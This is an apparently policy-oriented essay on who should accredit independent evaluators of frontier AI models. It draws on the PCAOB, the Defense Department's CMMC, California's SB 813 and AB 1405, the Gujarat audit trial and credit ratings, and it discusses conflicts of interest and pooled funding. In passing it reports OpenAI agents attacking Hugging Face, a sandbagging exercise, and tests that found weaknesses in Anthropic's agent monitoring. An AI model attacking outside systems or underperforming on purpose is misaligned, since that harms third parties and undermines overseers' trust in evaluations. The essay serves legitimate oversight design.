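The PCAOB started quickly. The SEC declared it ready to operate in April 2003, nine months after the Act, although its first chair had resigned by then. Inspectors carried out limited reviews of the four largest firms that year, and the board published the results in August 2004.

An AI oversight body would probably take longer to set up than the PCAOB did. The PCAOB could hire experienced auditors, adopt the profession's existing standards on an interim basis and start with the four firms that audited most large companies. An AI body would have few standards to adopt and few independent experts to hire.

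It would also be expensive for such a small field. If six developers underwent 12 audits a year between them, and each took four months of work to review, the body would need four full-time staff for reviews. Assessing five new applicants would take another five, on the assumptions used earlier for CAISI. With four more people to build test cases and 12 for investigations, legal work, security and management, the body would have 25 employees. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $6 million a year.

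If each audit cost $1 million, supervision would add about 50% to the developers' bill. The PCAOB's budget was roughly $400 million in 2025, but it can spread this over thousands of companies, which a body for frontier AI alone could not do. Such a body could share offices, lawyers and computer systems with an existing regulator, provided the regulator had no say in its decisions about evaluators.

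A separate legal identity does not protect a body from politics. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors, and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Senate left that provision out. The SEC then pushed out the board's chair, and in January 2026 it appointed a new chair and three other new members. The board's 2026 budget is about 9 per cent smaller than its 2025 budget. The PCAOB came close to abolition even though, after more than 20 years, it had established procedures, experienced staff and its own source of money, and a new AI body would be much easier to close.

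### The Defense Department's new accreditor

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) is a closer precedent in one respect, because its accreditor had to build a new profession of assessors. Most US defense contractors had only declared that they met the security requirements, and the Defense Department wanted proof that they were protecting sensitive information. Private assessors would inspect many of the contractors, and an accreditation body would approve the assessors.

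Volunteers, largely from the industry, set up that body as a non-profit in January 2020. The department gave it an exclusive role but no funding, so it depended on fees from the assessors, trainers and consultants who wanted to take part. Within months it advertised sponsorship packages costing up to $500,000. Critics called this pay-to-play, the body withdrew the offer, and its chair left the board.

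The accreditor approved its first assessor in 2021. Later that year the department suspended the roll-out and redesigned the programme. The final programme rule took effect in December 2024, and the requirements began to enter contracts in November 2025, almost six years after the accreditor was created. Most of the delay came from the department's redesign and rule-making rather than from the accreditor. But assessors had paid for training and approval long before contractors had to hire them.

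The process for authorising assessors also had problems. In January 2025 the department's inspector general reported that officials had not carried it out effectively and could not be sure that all assessors met the requirements. The accreditor and the department each handled part of the process, which made it easier for both to overlook a missing document.

The 2024 rule is meant to fix the weaknesses. It requires the accreditor to comply with ISO/IEC 17011 and have conflict-of-interest policies. Assessors must obtain accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, within 27 months of authorisation. It would have been better to set these conditions at the start. For frontier AI, the government should also pay the accreditor's running costs until there are enough evaluators to support it, because an accreditor that needs application fees to survive has a reason to approve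 applicants.

### California's search for an authority

California's legislature considered several authorities for the job of designating AI certifiers before it passed SB 813. The March 2025 version of the bill gave this job to the Attorney General, who would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court.

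The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) found several weaknesses in this version. The Attorney General had to judge whether applicants were independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold for independence. Once designated, an organisation would audit its own independence and report the result. The Attorney General also had to designate at least one organisation and could not modify its plan. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, thought only a handful of organisations would qualify, including itself, and hoped to become a certifier.

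A later version replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission and renamed the private organisations IVOs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the commission as proposed in June 2026 would have had seven members, including two from AI businesses, an academic with experience of AI safety research, and representatives of workers and civil society. It would have written minimum standards for complying with state law, and tougher standards, which IVOs would have applied, for systems that went well beyond what the law required.

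The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI standards in medicine, finance, transport and every other affected field. The committee suggested more staff and specialist working groups, which is a reasonable answer, since the PCAOB's five members do not inspect audits themselves either. But a very broad remit does make the necessary expertise harder to assemble. A commission for frontier evaluation alone would need a much more manageable range of experts, covering a few dangerous capabilities and the auditing of developers.

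Cost was a bigger difficulty. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an Assembly estimate from 5 August that the commission's continuing costs would probably total tens of millions of dollars. It would have needed staff, offices, contracts with AI experts and a formal rule-making process. The state's Department of Technology also feared that the commission would duplicate or contradict its own work under California's existing frontier AI law.

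On 24 August legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards, and gave the job of approving IVOs to the existing Government Operations Agency. Two days later they amended the independence rules. The 24 August text had barred an IVO from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final law drops "financial" from that test. An IVO may accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore satisfy the final law, though it would have had trouble meeting the earlier test.

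### What SB 813 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the agency to develop application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending or terminating them by 1 January 2028. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, although Kalkar and colleagues read 1 January 2028 as the date by which IVOs must be designated.

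The agency has to consider at least four things about an applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- whether its staff have enough technical expertise;
- how it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Grounds for suspension include misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. Each year, an IVO must report any changes in its governance and funding and summarise its methods.

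The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge will be useful, but the engineers' employers may later hire the IVOs, so the agency should write the final criteria itself and publish its reasons.

Compared with the PCAOB, the agency has few ways to supervise IVOs. SB 813 gives it no specific power to inspect an IVO's finished audits, sets no expiry date for a designation and provides no dedicated funding. The annual report will show what methods an IVO says it uses, but the agency would usually need to see some of its audits to know whether it uses them well.

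The law also leaves it unclear whether a laboratory that only tests models can become an IVO. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that runs only hacking tests might fall outside that definition, but another clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency should settle this early in its application rules, because some of the strongest frontier evaluators mostly do testing.

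### The auditor registry

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the kind SB 813 covers, including IVOs that conduct such audits, to register with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration still involves no test of competence.

Auditors must disclose their accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. They may not audit systems they helped to build. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

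Each report must describe the audit's limits, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

The law treats licensed accountants differently, deeming them to meet its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards and their reports cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. The board knows professional conduct well but may struggle to assess a complaint that an auditor misjudged a model's safeguards.

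The registry will cost less than the abandoned commission. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency can recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If only 100 auditors registered and the cost stayed at $5 million, the agency would have to charge each of them $50,000 a year to recover it all, which would be hard on small evaluators.

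### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after legislators removed the commission. In a letter dated 25 August, it argued that California was creating a class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. It also said the bill did not require auditors to have minimum experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts might still give weight to the state's designation. The association wanted California to build on national and international accreditation instead.

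The criticism of the criteria is largely right, because "sufficient technical expertise" could describe a team that has tested frontier models for years or one that has only read about testing them. The final law came after the letter but added none of the missing qualifications.

The argument about timing is weaker. In a 2025 letter on AB 1405, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and other technology associations complained that AI auditing lacked standards and a framework for holding auditors to account. The committee thought this was a likely reason bills requiring audits had failed. If legislators can't require audits until trustworthy auditors exist, and can't set up a way to identify them until they require audits, neither will happen. A voluntary designation is a fairly easy way to break the deadlock.

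Fathom's case for an earlier version of the bill partly addresses this. Fathom argued that IVOs could update their methods as the technology changed, and that California's approval could become a de facto national standard, much as other states recognise professional licences. The ability to update methods is a reason to use expert private evaluators, but it doesn't show that the agency can choose them well. A de facto national standard is close to what the Business Software Alliance fears.

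The association also objected to the bill's treatment of lawsuits. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under the scheme, but the audit does not decide the case. The association warned that companies might feel forced to buy supposedly voluntary audits in case someone sued them, and it asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. The final law provides only that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, so a company without an audit still has some reason to worry.

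The agency can address much of the objection about competence without a new law. SB 813 requires it to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and the four considerations are only a minimum. The agency could require a record of comparable work, accept accreditation from a recognised body where a suitable programme exists, and make applicants pass a practical test on models with planted problems. It has until January 2028 to write these requirements, but building the test will probably take longer than writing them.

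## Keeping evaluators and their accreditor independent of AI companies

An accreditor can use planted problems to test whether an evaluator is able to find faults. It has to investigate separately whether the evaluator will report faults when the developer is paying, or when some of the evaluator's staff hope to work for the developer. The accreditor also has to keep AI companies from influencing its own decisions.

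### How a developer can influence an evaluator

A developer that chooses its evaluator has influence before the work begins. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer, even if nobody asks it to change its report. Payment adds to the pressure, especially on small organisations that could not easily replace a large client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators are in this position.

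An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company to give it access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the non-profit evaluator METR and from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, according to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). But they could not query the model involved, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

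Control over what evaluators publish can matter as much as their access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

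An evaluator's staff can also have personal conflicts of interest. Evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Staff may also want jobs at the companies they assess.

Friendships and shared opinions are harder to deal with. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a Center for Democracy and Technology paper quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups also tend to agree about which risks matter, so an evaluator might overlook the same problem as the developer even if it isn't trying to please the developer.

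METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules. That seems too strong for the whole organisation, because METR could assign people without such ties. SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, which is harder to answer because changing staff would not fix it.

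### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay evaluators comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to undergo yearly audits by private auditors. The factories chose and paid the auditors, although the state had to approve them first. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

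The trial covered 473 factories and ran for two years. The researchers put about half the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians carried out back-checks, which meant returning to a random sample of factories to measure the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

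Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit, while the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

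Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more honestly at factories under the new rules but kept filing false reports at the others. The difference can't be explained by their competence or the state's approval, which were the same in both cases. An accreditor that checked only whether these auditors could measure dust correctly would have approved them all.

### What carries over to a handful of developers

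The trial is good evidence that auditors' honesty can depend on who chooses and pays them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A scheme that assigned AI evaluators at random but never checked their work would leave out a change that may have been essential.

Back-checks would be harder for AI evaluations. A technician can return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but a second AI evaluator needs the same version of the model and the same access, and may still honestly disagree with the first. The UK team in the sandbagging exercise, for example, judged honest models to be underperforming without being bribed to do so. Planted problems with known answers are a better basis for rewards, because paying AI evaluators for agreement with a second evaluator could teach them to guess what the other would say.

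The number of companies matters too. Suppose six developers each have two audits a year, and a fund assigns each audit at random to one of five evaluators. An evaluator that has just annoyed a developer has a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of being assigned at least one of that developer's next four audits, so it will probably need access from the same staff again within two years. If the fund repeated a fifth of all audits, it would repeat only two or three a year, so a lenient evaluator could go unnoticed for a long time.

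Random assignment also works best when the auditors are interchangeable. The auditors in Gujarat measured a standard list of pollutants, but perhaps only two of the five AI evaluators could run a demanding biology test. If one of those two had a conflict of interest, the fund would have to assign the other.

Finally, the factories faced a regulator that could punish them. A more honest report on an AI model might change little if no authority has to act on it. The trial's 80 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI, even though the same incentives exist in AI evaluation.

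### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when a government approves evaluators but lets their customers choose among them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission designated certain agencies as nationally recognised, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies. Kalkar and colleagues explain that if one agency would not give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to another.

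Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress created, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Shopping for ratings contributed to this failure, but the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. The official designation kept up demand for the ratings but did little to make them accurate.

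In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to securities, which would have ended much of issuers' shopping for favorable ratings. The final law only required a study of the idea, and the SEC never introduced such a system.

The same thing could happen in AI, because accreditation does not stop a developer from picking the most lenient accredited evaluator. For example, five accredited evaluators might find a serious weakness in a developer's safeguards 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 per cent of the time. If a fund assigned them at random, they would miss the weakness in 20 per cent of audits on average. A developer that always picked the most lenient one would raise that to 30 per cent.

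A developer that could hide unwelcome results would do even better. If it hired three evaluators, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of finding the weakness, there would be a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one missed it. The developer could then publish only a report that missed it.

An accreditor needs no power over developers to address hidden results. It can require accredited evaluators to enter every engagement in a public register before starting work, and to report when a developer ends one early or blocks publication. The public would then know that two other reports existed. The accreditor can address leniency only by raising its pass mark and publishing how each evaluator did on the planted problems.

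### What AEF-1 and other conflict rules can do

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is the main standard written specifically to keep AI evaluators independent. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write it, and all three organisations were early adopters, so evaluators wrote rules for themselves. That is normal for a young profession, but an accreditor should treat AEF-1 as a starting point.

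AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. One such policy, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, discloses that the non-profit received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, though it had done none when it last updated the policy.

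The figures Transluce published show how much depends on the wording of an accreditor's rules. Under a limit on income from AI companies, Transluce's share would be zero, but if the limit included donations from those companies' employees, it would be 38 per cent. The second limit is a better measure of independence, because a donor whose wealth is in a company's shares has an interest in how an evaluation of that company turns out. An accreditor could count such donations in full and cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from people at any one developer. It would need to phase in the cap, because a sudden change might force some of the best evaluators to close.

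Kalkar and colleagues endorse the forum's rule that people should not evaluate a developer if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. This is one of the easier rules to enforce, since staff can sign declarations and the accreditor can penalise false ones. The rule should also cover share options.

Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Koivula and Tlaie cite the cautionary case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. An accreditor can check compliance by examining contracts and invoices. Under this rule, an evaluator could still help a developer by describing a fault and saying what evidence would show that the developer had fixed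 it.

A waiting period is needed to keep the prospect of future jobs from influencing auditors. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in either direction between developers and auditors. Rotating staff would also help limit the influence of friendships between auditors and developers' employees, but the new staff would need time to learn the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that waiting periods could make recruitment harder, and that there are too few experts to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer. They would rely more on disclosing conflicts and managing them case by case.

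That is reasonable for a past job or a friendship, but not for shares or a pending job offer, which a person can give up. For the conflicts that remain, the accreditor could require a colleague without ties to the developer to review the findings.

### Paying from a pool and assigning evaluators

Conflict-of-interest rules still let developers hire their own evaluators. A pooled fund would take that choice away from developers, as in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

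If these are annual sums, six developers would contribute at least $60 million a year. That would easily cover the roughly $18 million needed: $12 million for twelve audits at $1 million each, and about $6 million for the 25-person oversight body sketched earlier.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more detailed process for assigning evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. An allocation committee would first reject bids that fell short on technical quality, staffing or security, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, they would take turns or compete. The developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or missing qualification, but could not choose one. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, so evaluators would gain nothing by reporting more or fewer faults.

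Contributions would have to be compulsory, or a developer that disliked its evaluator could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues discuss a voluntary alternative, Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so it couldn't cut off the money in response to one decision. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A similar trust for AI evaluation would be a decent temporary arrangement, provided the developers paid in several years of funding at the start.

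Kalkar and colleagues would place the fund's administrator inside the body that approves evaluators, though with separate governance. This seems unwise, because if the fund ran short of evaluators, its administrators would want their co-workers to approve more. Completely separate organisations would cost a little more but avoid that pressure.

A fund also can't make a developer cooperate. The developer's staff may give less help to a randomly assigned evaluator than to one the developer invited, so the law or contract creating the fund should specify what access evaluators must receive.

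### Embedded evaluators as a test case

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Two short assessments had shown that such access could be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that in March one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second assessment, an investigation at OpenAI, followed in the summer.

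Embedding improves access but strengthens several other forms of influence. The evaluators share offices with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues compare them with US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors, at least two of whom are stationed at every nuclear plant. Those inspectors work for a public authority and have a legal right to be there, whereas an embedded AI evaluator needs the company's permission.

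On 18 September Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, and the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter. The arrangement seems to conflict with the letter's condition that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (Constellation Research, 2025) describes an earlier deal under which Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to help clients adopt Claude. A damaging evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

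Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc reports that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better but said neither exists yet. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own test of independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture would probably pass the financial part of that test. Even if all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. METR or Transluce might find it much harder to lose a major source of money. But a test based only on dependence would miss Accenture's main conflict, which is that, unlike METR, it has a product to sell.

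An accreditor should apply both tests. On the evidence so far, it should not accredit Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, and Accenture's similar partnership with OpenAI raises the same problem there. Anthropic says that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. That might be acceptable if Faculty had separate management and pay and could publish without the parent company's consent, though Accenture would still own it. (Several signatories of the open letter work for evaluators that compete with Accenture for this work, so they have an interest in the condition too. It's still a sensible condition.)

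METR has begun receiving employee-like access at Anthropic and will publish its results. METR's finances look fairly secure, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its difficulties are its disclosed social ties and Anthropic's control of publication. The open letter would limit redactions to critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic described its redactions in the October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that might well qualify under the letter's limits. Even with a narrow list of permitted reasons, someone other than the developer therefore needs to decide whether a reason applies.

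Much of the open letter concerns things that only a developer can provide, such as access, a quick and limited review before publication, and protection from retaliation. An accreditor cannot order a developer to provide them, but it can forbid accredited evaluators from signing contracts that leave them out. Developers will have to accept those terms if the law requires them to use accredited evaluators, but if accreditation is voluntary, they can hire unaccredited ones instead.

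### How companies could influence the accreditor

AI companies could also influence the accreditor through its income, its committees and the experts it borrows. Fees are the most obvious risk. An accreditor that depends on evaluators' application fees, as the Defense Department's did, has a reason to please the evaluators and, indirectly, the developers who hire them. If six developers instead funded a $6 million oversight body in equal shares, each could remove $1 million by withdrawing. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, prevents developers from withdrawing their share.

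Giving developers committee seats is useful because they know things about their models that nobody else does. But a company engineer who helps write the criteria may unintentionally treat their employer's current practice as the standard. Developers and evaluators should be able to submit evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote on the criteria or on individual evaluators.

The outside experts an accreditor borrows as assessors are the hardest to keep independent, because nearly all of them come from the same small group. METR's report on frontier risks, for example, drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor who owned shares in any of those companies would have some interest in whether METR gained accreditation. An assessor with a conflict of interest involving one developer therefore has a conflict in judging most of the evaluators that seek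 accreditation.

Suppose 100 people in a country could competently assess a frontier evaluator. If 40 own shares in a developer or recently worked for one, and another 40 work for evaluators, 20 are left for the accreditor to hire. It could probably fill the five posts needed to assess five applicants a year, but it couldn't be selective, and some of the 20 would not want the job.

The accreditor can draw on more people if, like a general accreditation body, it separates advice from decisions. A specialist from a rival evaluator could explain whether a test was too easy, while people with no ties to the industry decided on the application. Recruiting from neighbouring fields would also help. A forensic scientist or an experienced penetration tester may know little about language models but will recognise a badly blinded trial or a half-hearted attack. They are also less likely to share the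 AI industry's assumptions.

### What each accreditor could check and enforce

The three candidates differ in what they could find out, what they could do about it and who could put pressure on them.

| | General accreditation body | Government AI institute | Dedicated oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could check best | Ownership, contracts, invoices and staff declarations | Whether limited access or weak testing distorted a result | Finished evaluations, and patterns across evaluators |
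| What it could enforce | Suspend or withdraw accreditation, or narrow its scope | Refuse or revoke a licence, under a law | Penalties and assignment of evaluators, under a law |
| Source of income | Fees from many industries | Public money, perhaps with licence fees | A levy on developers, or fees from evaluators |
| Source of experts | Mostly contractors | Its own staff, some of them from AI companies | Permanent staff from the same small pool |

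A general accreditation body has the income least dependent on AI companies, and it could easily establish that Accenture sells Claude-related services. But accreditation law gives it power only over the evaluator. Because it would rely on borrowed experts, it also might not notice that an evaluator had stopped testing just as the results became awkward.

A government AI institute is more likely to notice, because its staff test the same models. It also needs no money from developers, but it needs their goodwill, and its staff may be thinking about future jobs with them. Its testing and licensing roles would still conflict even if every developer behaved perfectly.

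A dedicated body could compare evaluators over time. If a developer always hired the evaluator that reported the fewest faults, the body could notice and inspect that evaluator's next report. If a compulsory levy funded the body, it could also work alongside a separate fund that assigned evaluators. Of the three options, it would be the best at dealing with a developer's choice of evaluator, but also the most exposed to company influence if its levy were voluntary or its founding staff came mainly from the companies.

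A general accreditation body is good enough to keep evaluators' contracts and shareholdings free of conflicts of interest, and it could start sooner than a government AI institute or a new oversight agency. But none of the three could take the choice of evaluator away from developers unless developers agreed to accept the evaluators assigned to them or a law required them to.

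## Giving the accreditor legal authority and public legitimacy

A law that made developers accept the evaluators assigned to them would give considerable power to whoever accredits those evaluators. One of the accreditor's decisions could put an evaluator out of business or leave the public relying on bad tests. An accreditor is legitimate if the people harmed by its decisions still have good reason to accept its right to make them.

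### What to check

That sounds vague, but a legislator or judge can check most of it by asking the accreditor for seven things:

- a law, regulation or official appointment that names it and limits its powers;
- criteria that applicants and the public can read in advance;
- written reasons for each decision;
- an appeal to people who did not make the original decision;
- a way for anyone, including a developer's employees, to complain about an evaluator or the accreditor;
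- a role for people whom AI failures could harm, as well as for companies and evaluators;
- a procedure for finding and correcting its own mistakes, with an outsider who can impose consequences.

ABET accredits engineering degrees without being part of government. Kalkar and colleagues note that it publishes its criteria, uses expert peer review, reassesses programs periodically and has a formal appeals process. Much of its authority comes from employers and state licensing boards that choose to rely on it.

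| | General accreditation body | Government AI institute | Dedicated oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Official appointment for UKAS; for ANAB, acceptance by each agency that uses it | Could run a voluntary scheme now, but needs a law to license | Its founding law |
| Criteria | International standards, which readers usually have to buy | Regulations, though some details may be secret | Depends on the founding law |
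| Reasons | Detailed findings for the applicant; little for the public | Brief reasons for a refusal, under US law | Could publish the faults it finds, as the PCAOB does |
| Appeal | Internal process that ISO/IEC 17011 requires | Internal review if there is one, then the courts | A parent regulator or tribunal, then the courts |
| Complaints | Process that ISO/IEC 17011 requires | Ordinary government channels, unless the law adds one | Could trigger an inspection of finished work |
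| Affected people | Seats on advisory committees | Elections and public consultation | Board seats, if the law reserves them |
| Correcting errors | Peer evaluation; loss of official recognition | Legislators, public auditors and courts | Parent regulator, legislators and courts |

General accreditation bodies do best on routine fairness, because they need working appeals and complaints processes to keep their own standing. They do worst on representation. A committee of laboratories, manufacturers and regulators may be enough for soil testing, but AI evaluation also matters to others, such as hospitals that criminals could attack with a model's help. A dedicated body's authority and legitimacy depend almost entirely on how well legislators write its founding law.

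Affected people should help decide which risks evaluators must be able to test for and what the public version of a report must include, though they don't need to judge whether an evaluator's practice computers work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT, warns that badly designed third-party assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

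### Refusals, appeals and complaints

Suppose an accreditor refuses to approve an evaluator's hacking test because it thinks the evaluator's staff are bad at eliciting a model's capabilities, and the evaluator says the accreditor's assessors were wrong. A court could decide whether the accreditor followed its own rules, but judges are usually reluctant to overrule a specialist on a technical question.

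If an evaluator appeals after being refused accreditation for weak testing, a technical appeal panel could settle the dispute by having an independent specialist repeat the test on the same model in the same amount of time. The refusal should stand if the specialist elicits much stronger performance from the model than the evaluator did. The panel would need members who had no part in the first decision, and because the field is so small, some of them might have to come from abroad.

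The design by Kalkar and colleagues includes an authority that settles access disputes and panels that review contested findings, but neither would hear an evaluator's appeal against the oversight body itself. Anyone who adopts the design should add a way to make such an appeal.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American federal agencies must already give brief reasons, in normal cases, when they refuse an application. Before revoking a licence, an agency must usually give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted wilfully or public safety requires faster action. The Act's definition of a licence includes certificates, registrations and other approvals, so an agency could not avoid these duties by calling its approval a designation. If CAISI became the licensor, an IVO with one obsolete method would probably get a chance to replace it before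 losing its licence. The Act does not impose these duties on ANAB because it is a private body.

Appeals are harder to handle when the evidence is secret. A government institute might refuse to accredit a biology evaluator because the evaluator's harmless stand-in task does not resemble a classified one. In national security cases with a similar problem, British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. An appeal panel could use a cleared scientist in the same way. The evaluator would still not learn the full reason for the refusal, but the scientist would have tested that reason on its behalf.

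Appeals also push accreditors towards leniency. An evaluator that loses its accreditation knows about the decision and has a strong reason to appeal, whereas people at risk from a careless evaluator may never hear that the accreditor approved it. An accreditor that wants to avoid appeals will therefore approve doubtful applicants. To counter this, outsiders should be able to challenge an approval as well as complain about an evaluator's conduct. The accreditor should also publish how many complaints it received and what it did about them.

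An accreditor that discovers it approved an evaluator wrongly should withdraw the approval, identify the reports the evaluator issued in the meantime, and tell the regulators, courts and customers who relied on them. Someone else should then find out how the mistake happened. Public bodies often have an auditor for this. Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, reports on a review that found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks in Virginia's state government. The review criticised the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which legislators had considered as a licensor of AI evaluators. It is better to learn about such weaknesses before giving an agency that job.

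### What approval can do in law

An accreditor's approval has little effect if it only adds an evaluator's name to a public list. It matters much more if evaluators need it to do their work, if courts take account of it, or if governments buy only from companies that an approved evaluator has assessed.

| Effect | Example | What a wrong approval could do | Procedure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of selling to government | The US Defense Department's cybersecurity programme | Let a supplier's weaknesses go unnoticed | Published criteria, written reasons, complaints |
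| Evidence in court | California's and Connecticut's laws | Help a company defeat an injured person's claim | The above, plus a public record of the evaluator's scope and conflicts, and a right to challenge its findings |
| Permission to work | The Great American AI Act draft | Put a weak evaluator in a small protected market | The above, plus notice, a hearing and an independent appeal |
| Immunity from lawsuits | The same draft | Leave victims unable to sue a careless evaluator | The above, plus regular inspection of finished work |

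The order is only a guide. If government is an evaluator's main source of work, a procurement condition can be as harsh as a licensing requirement.

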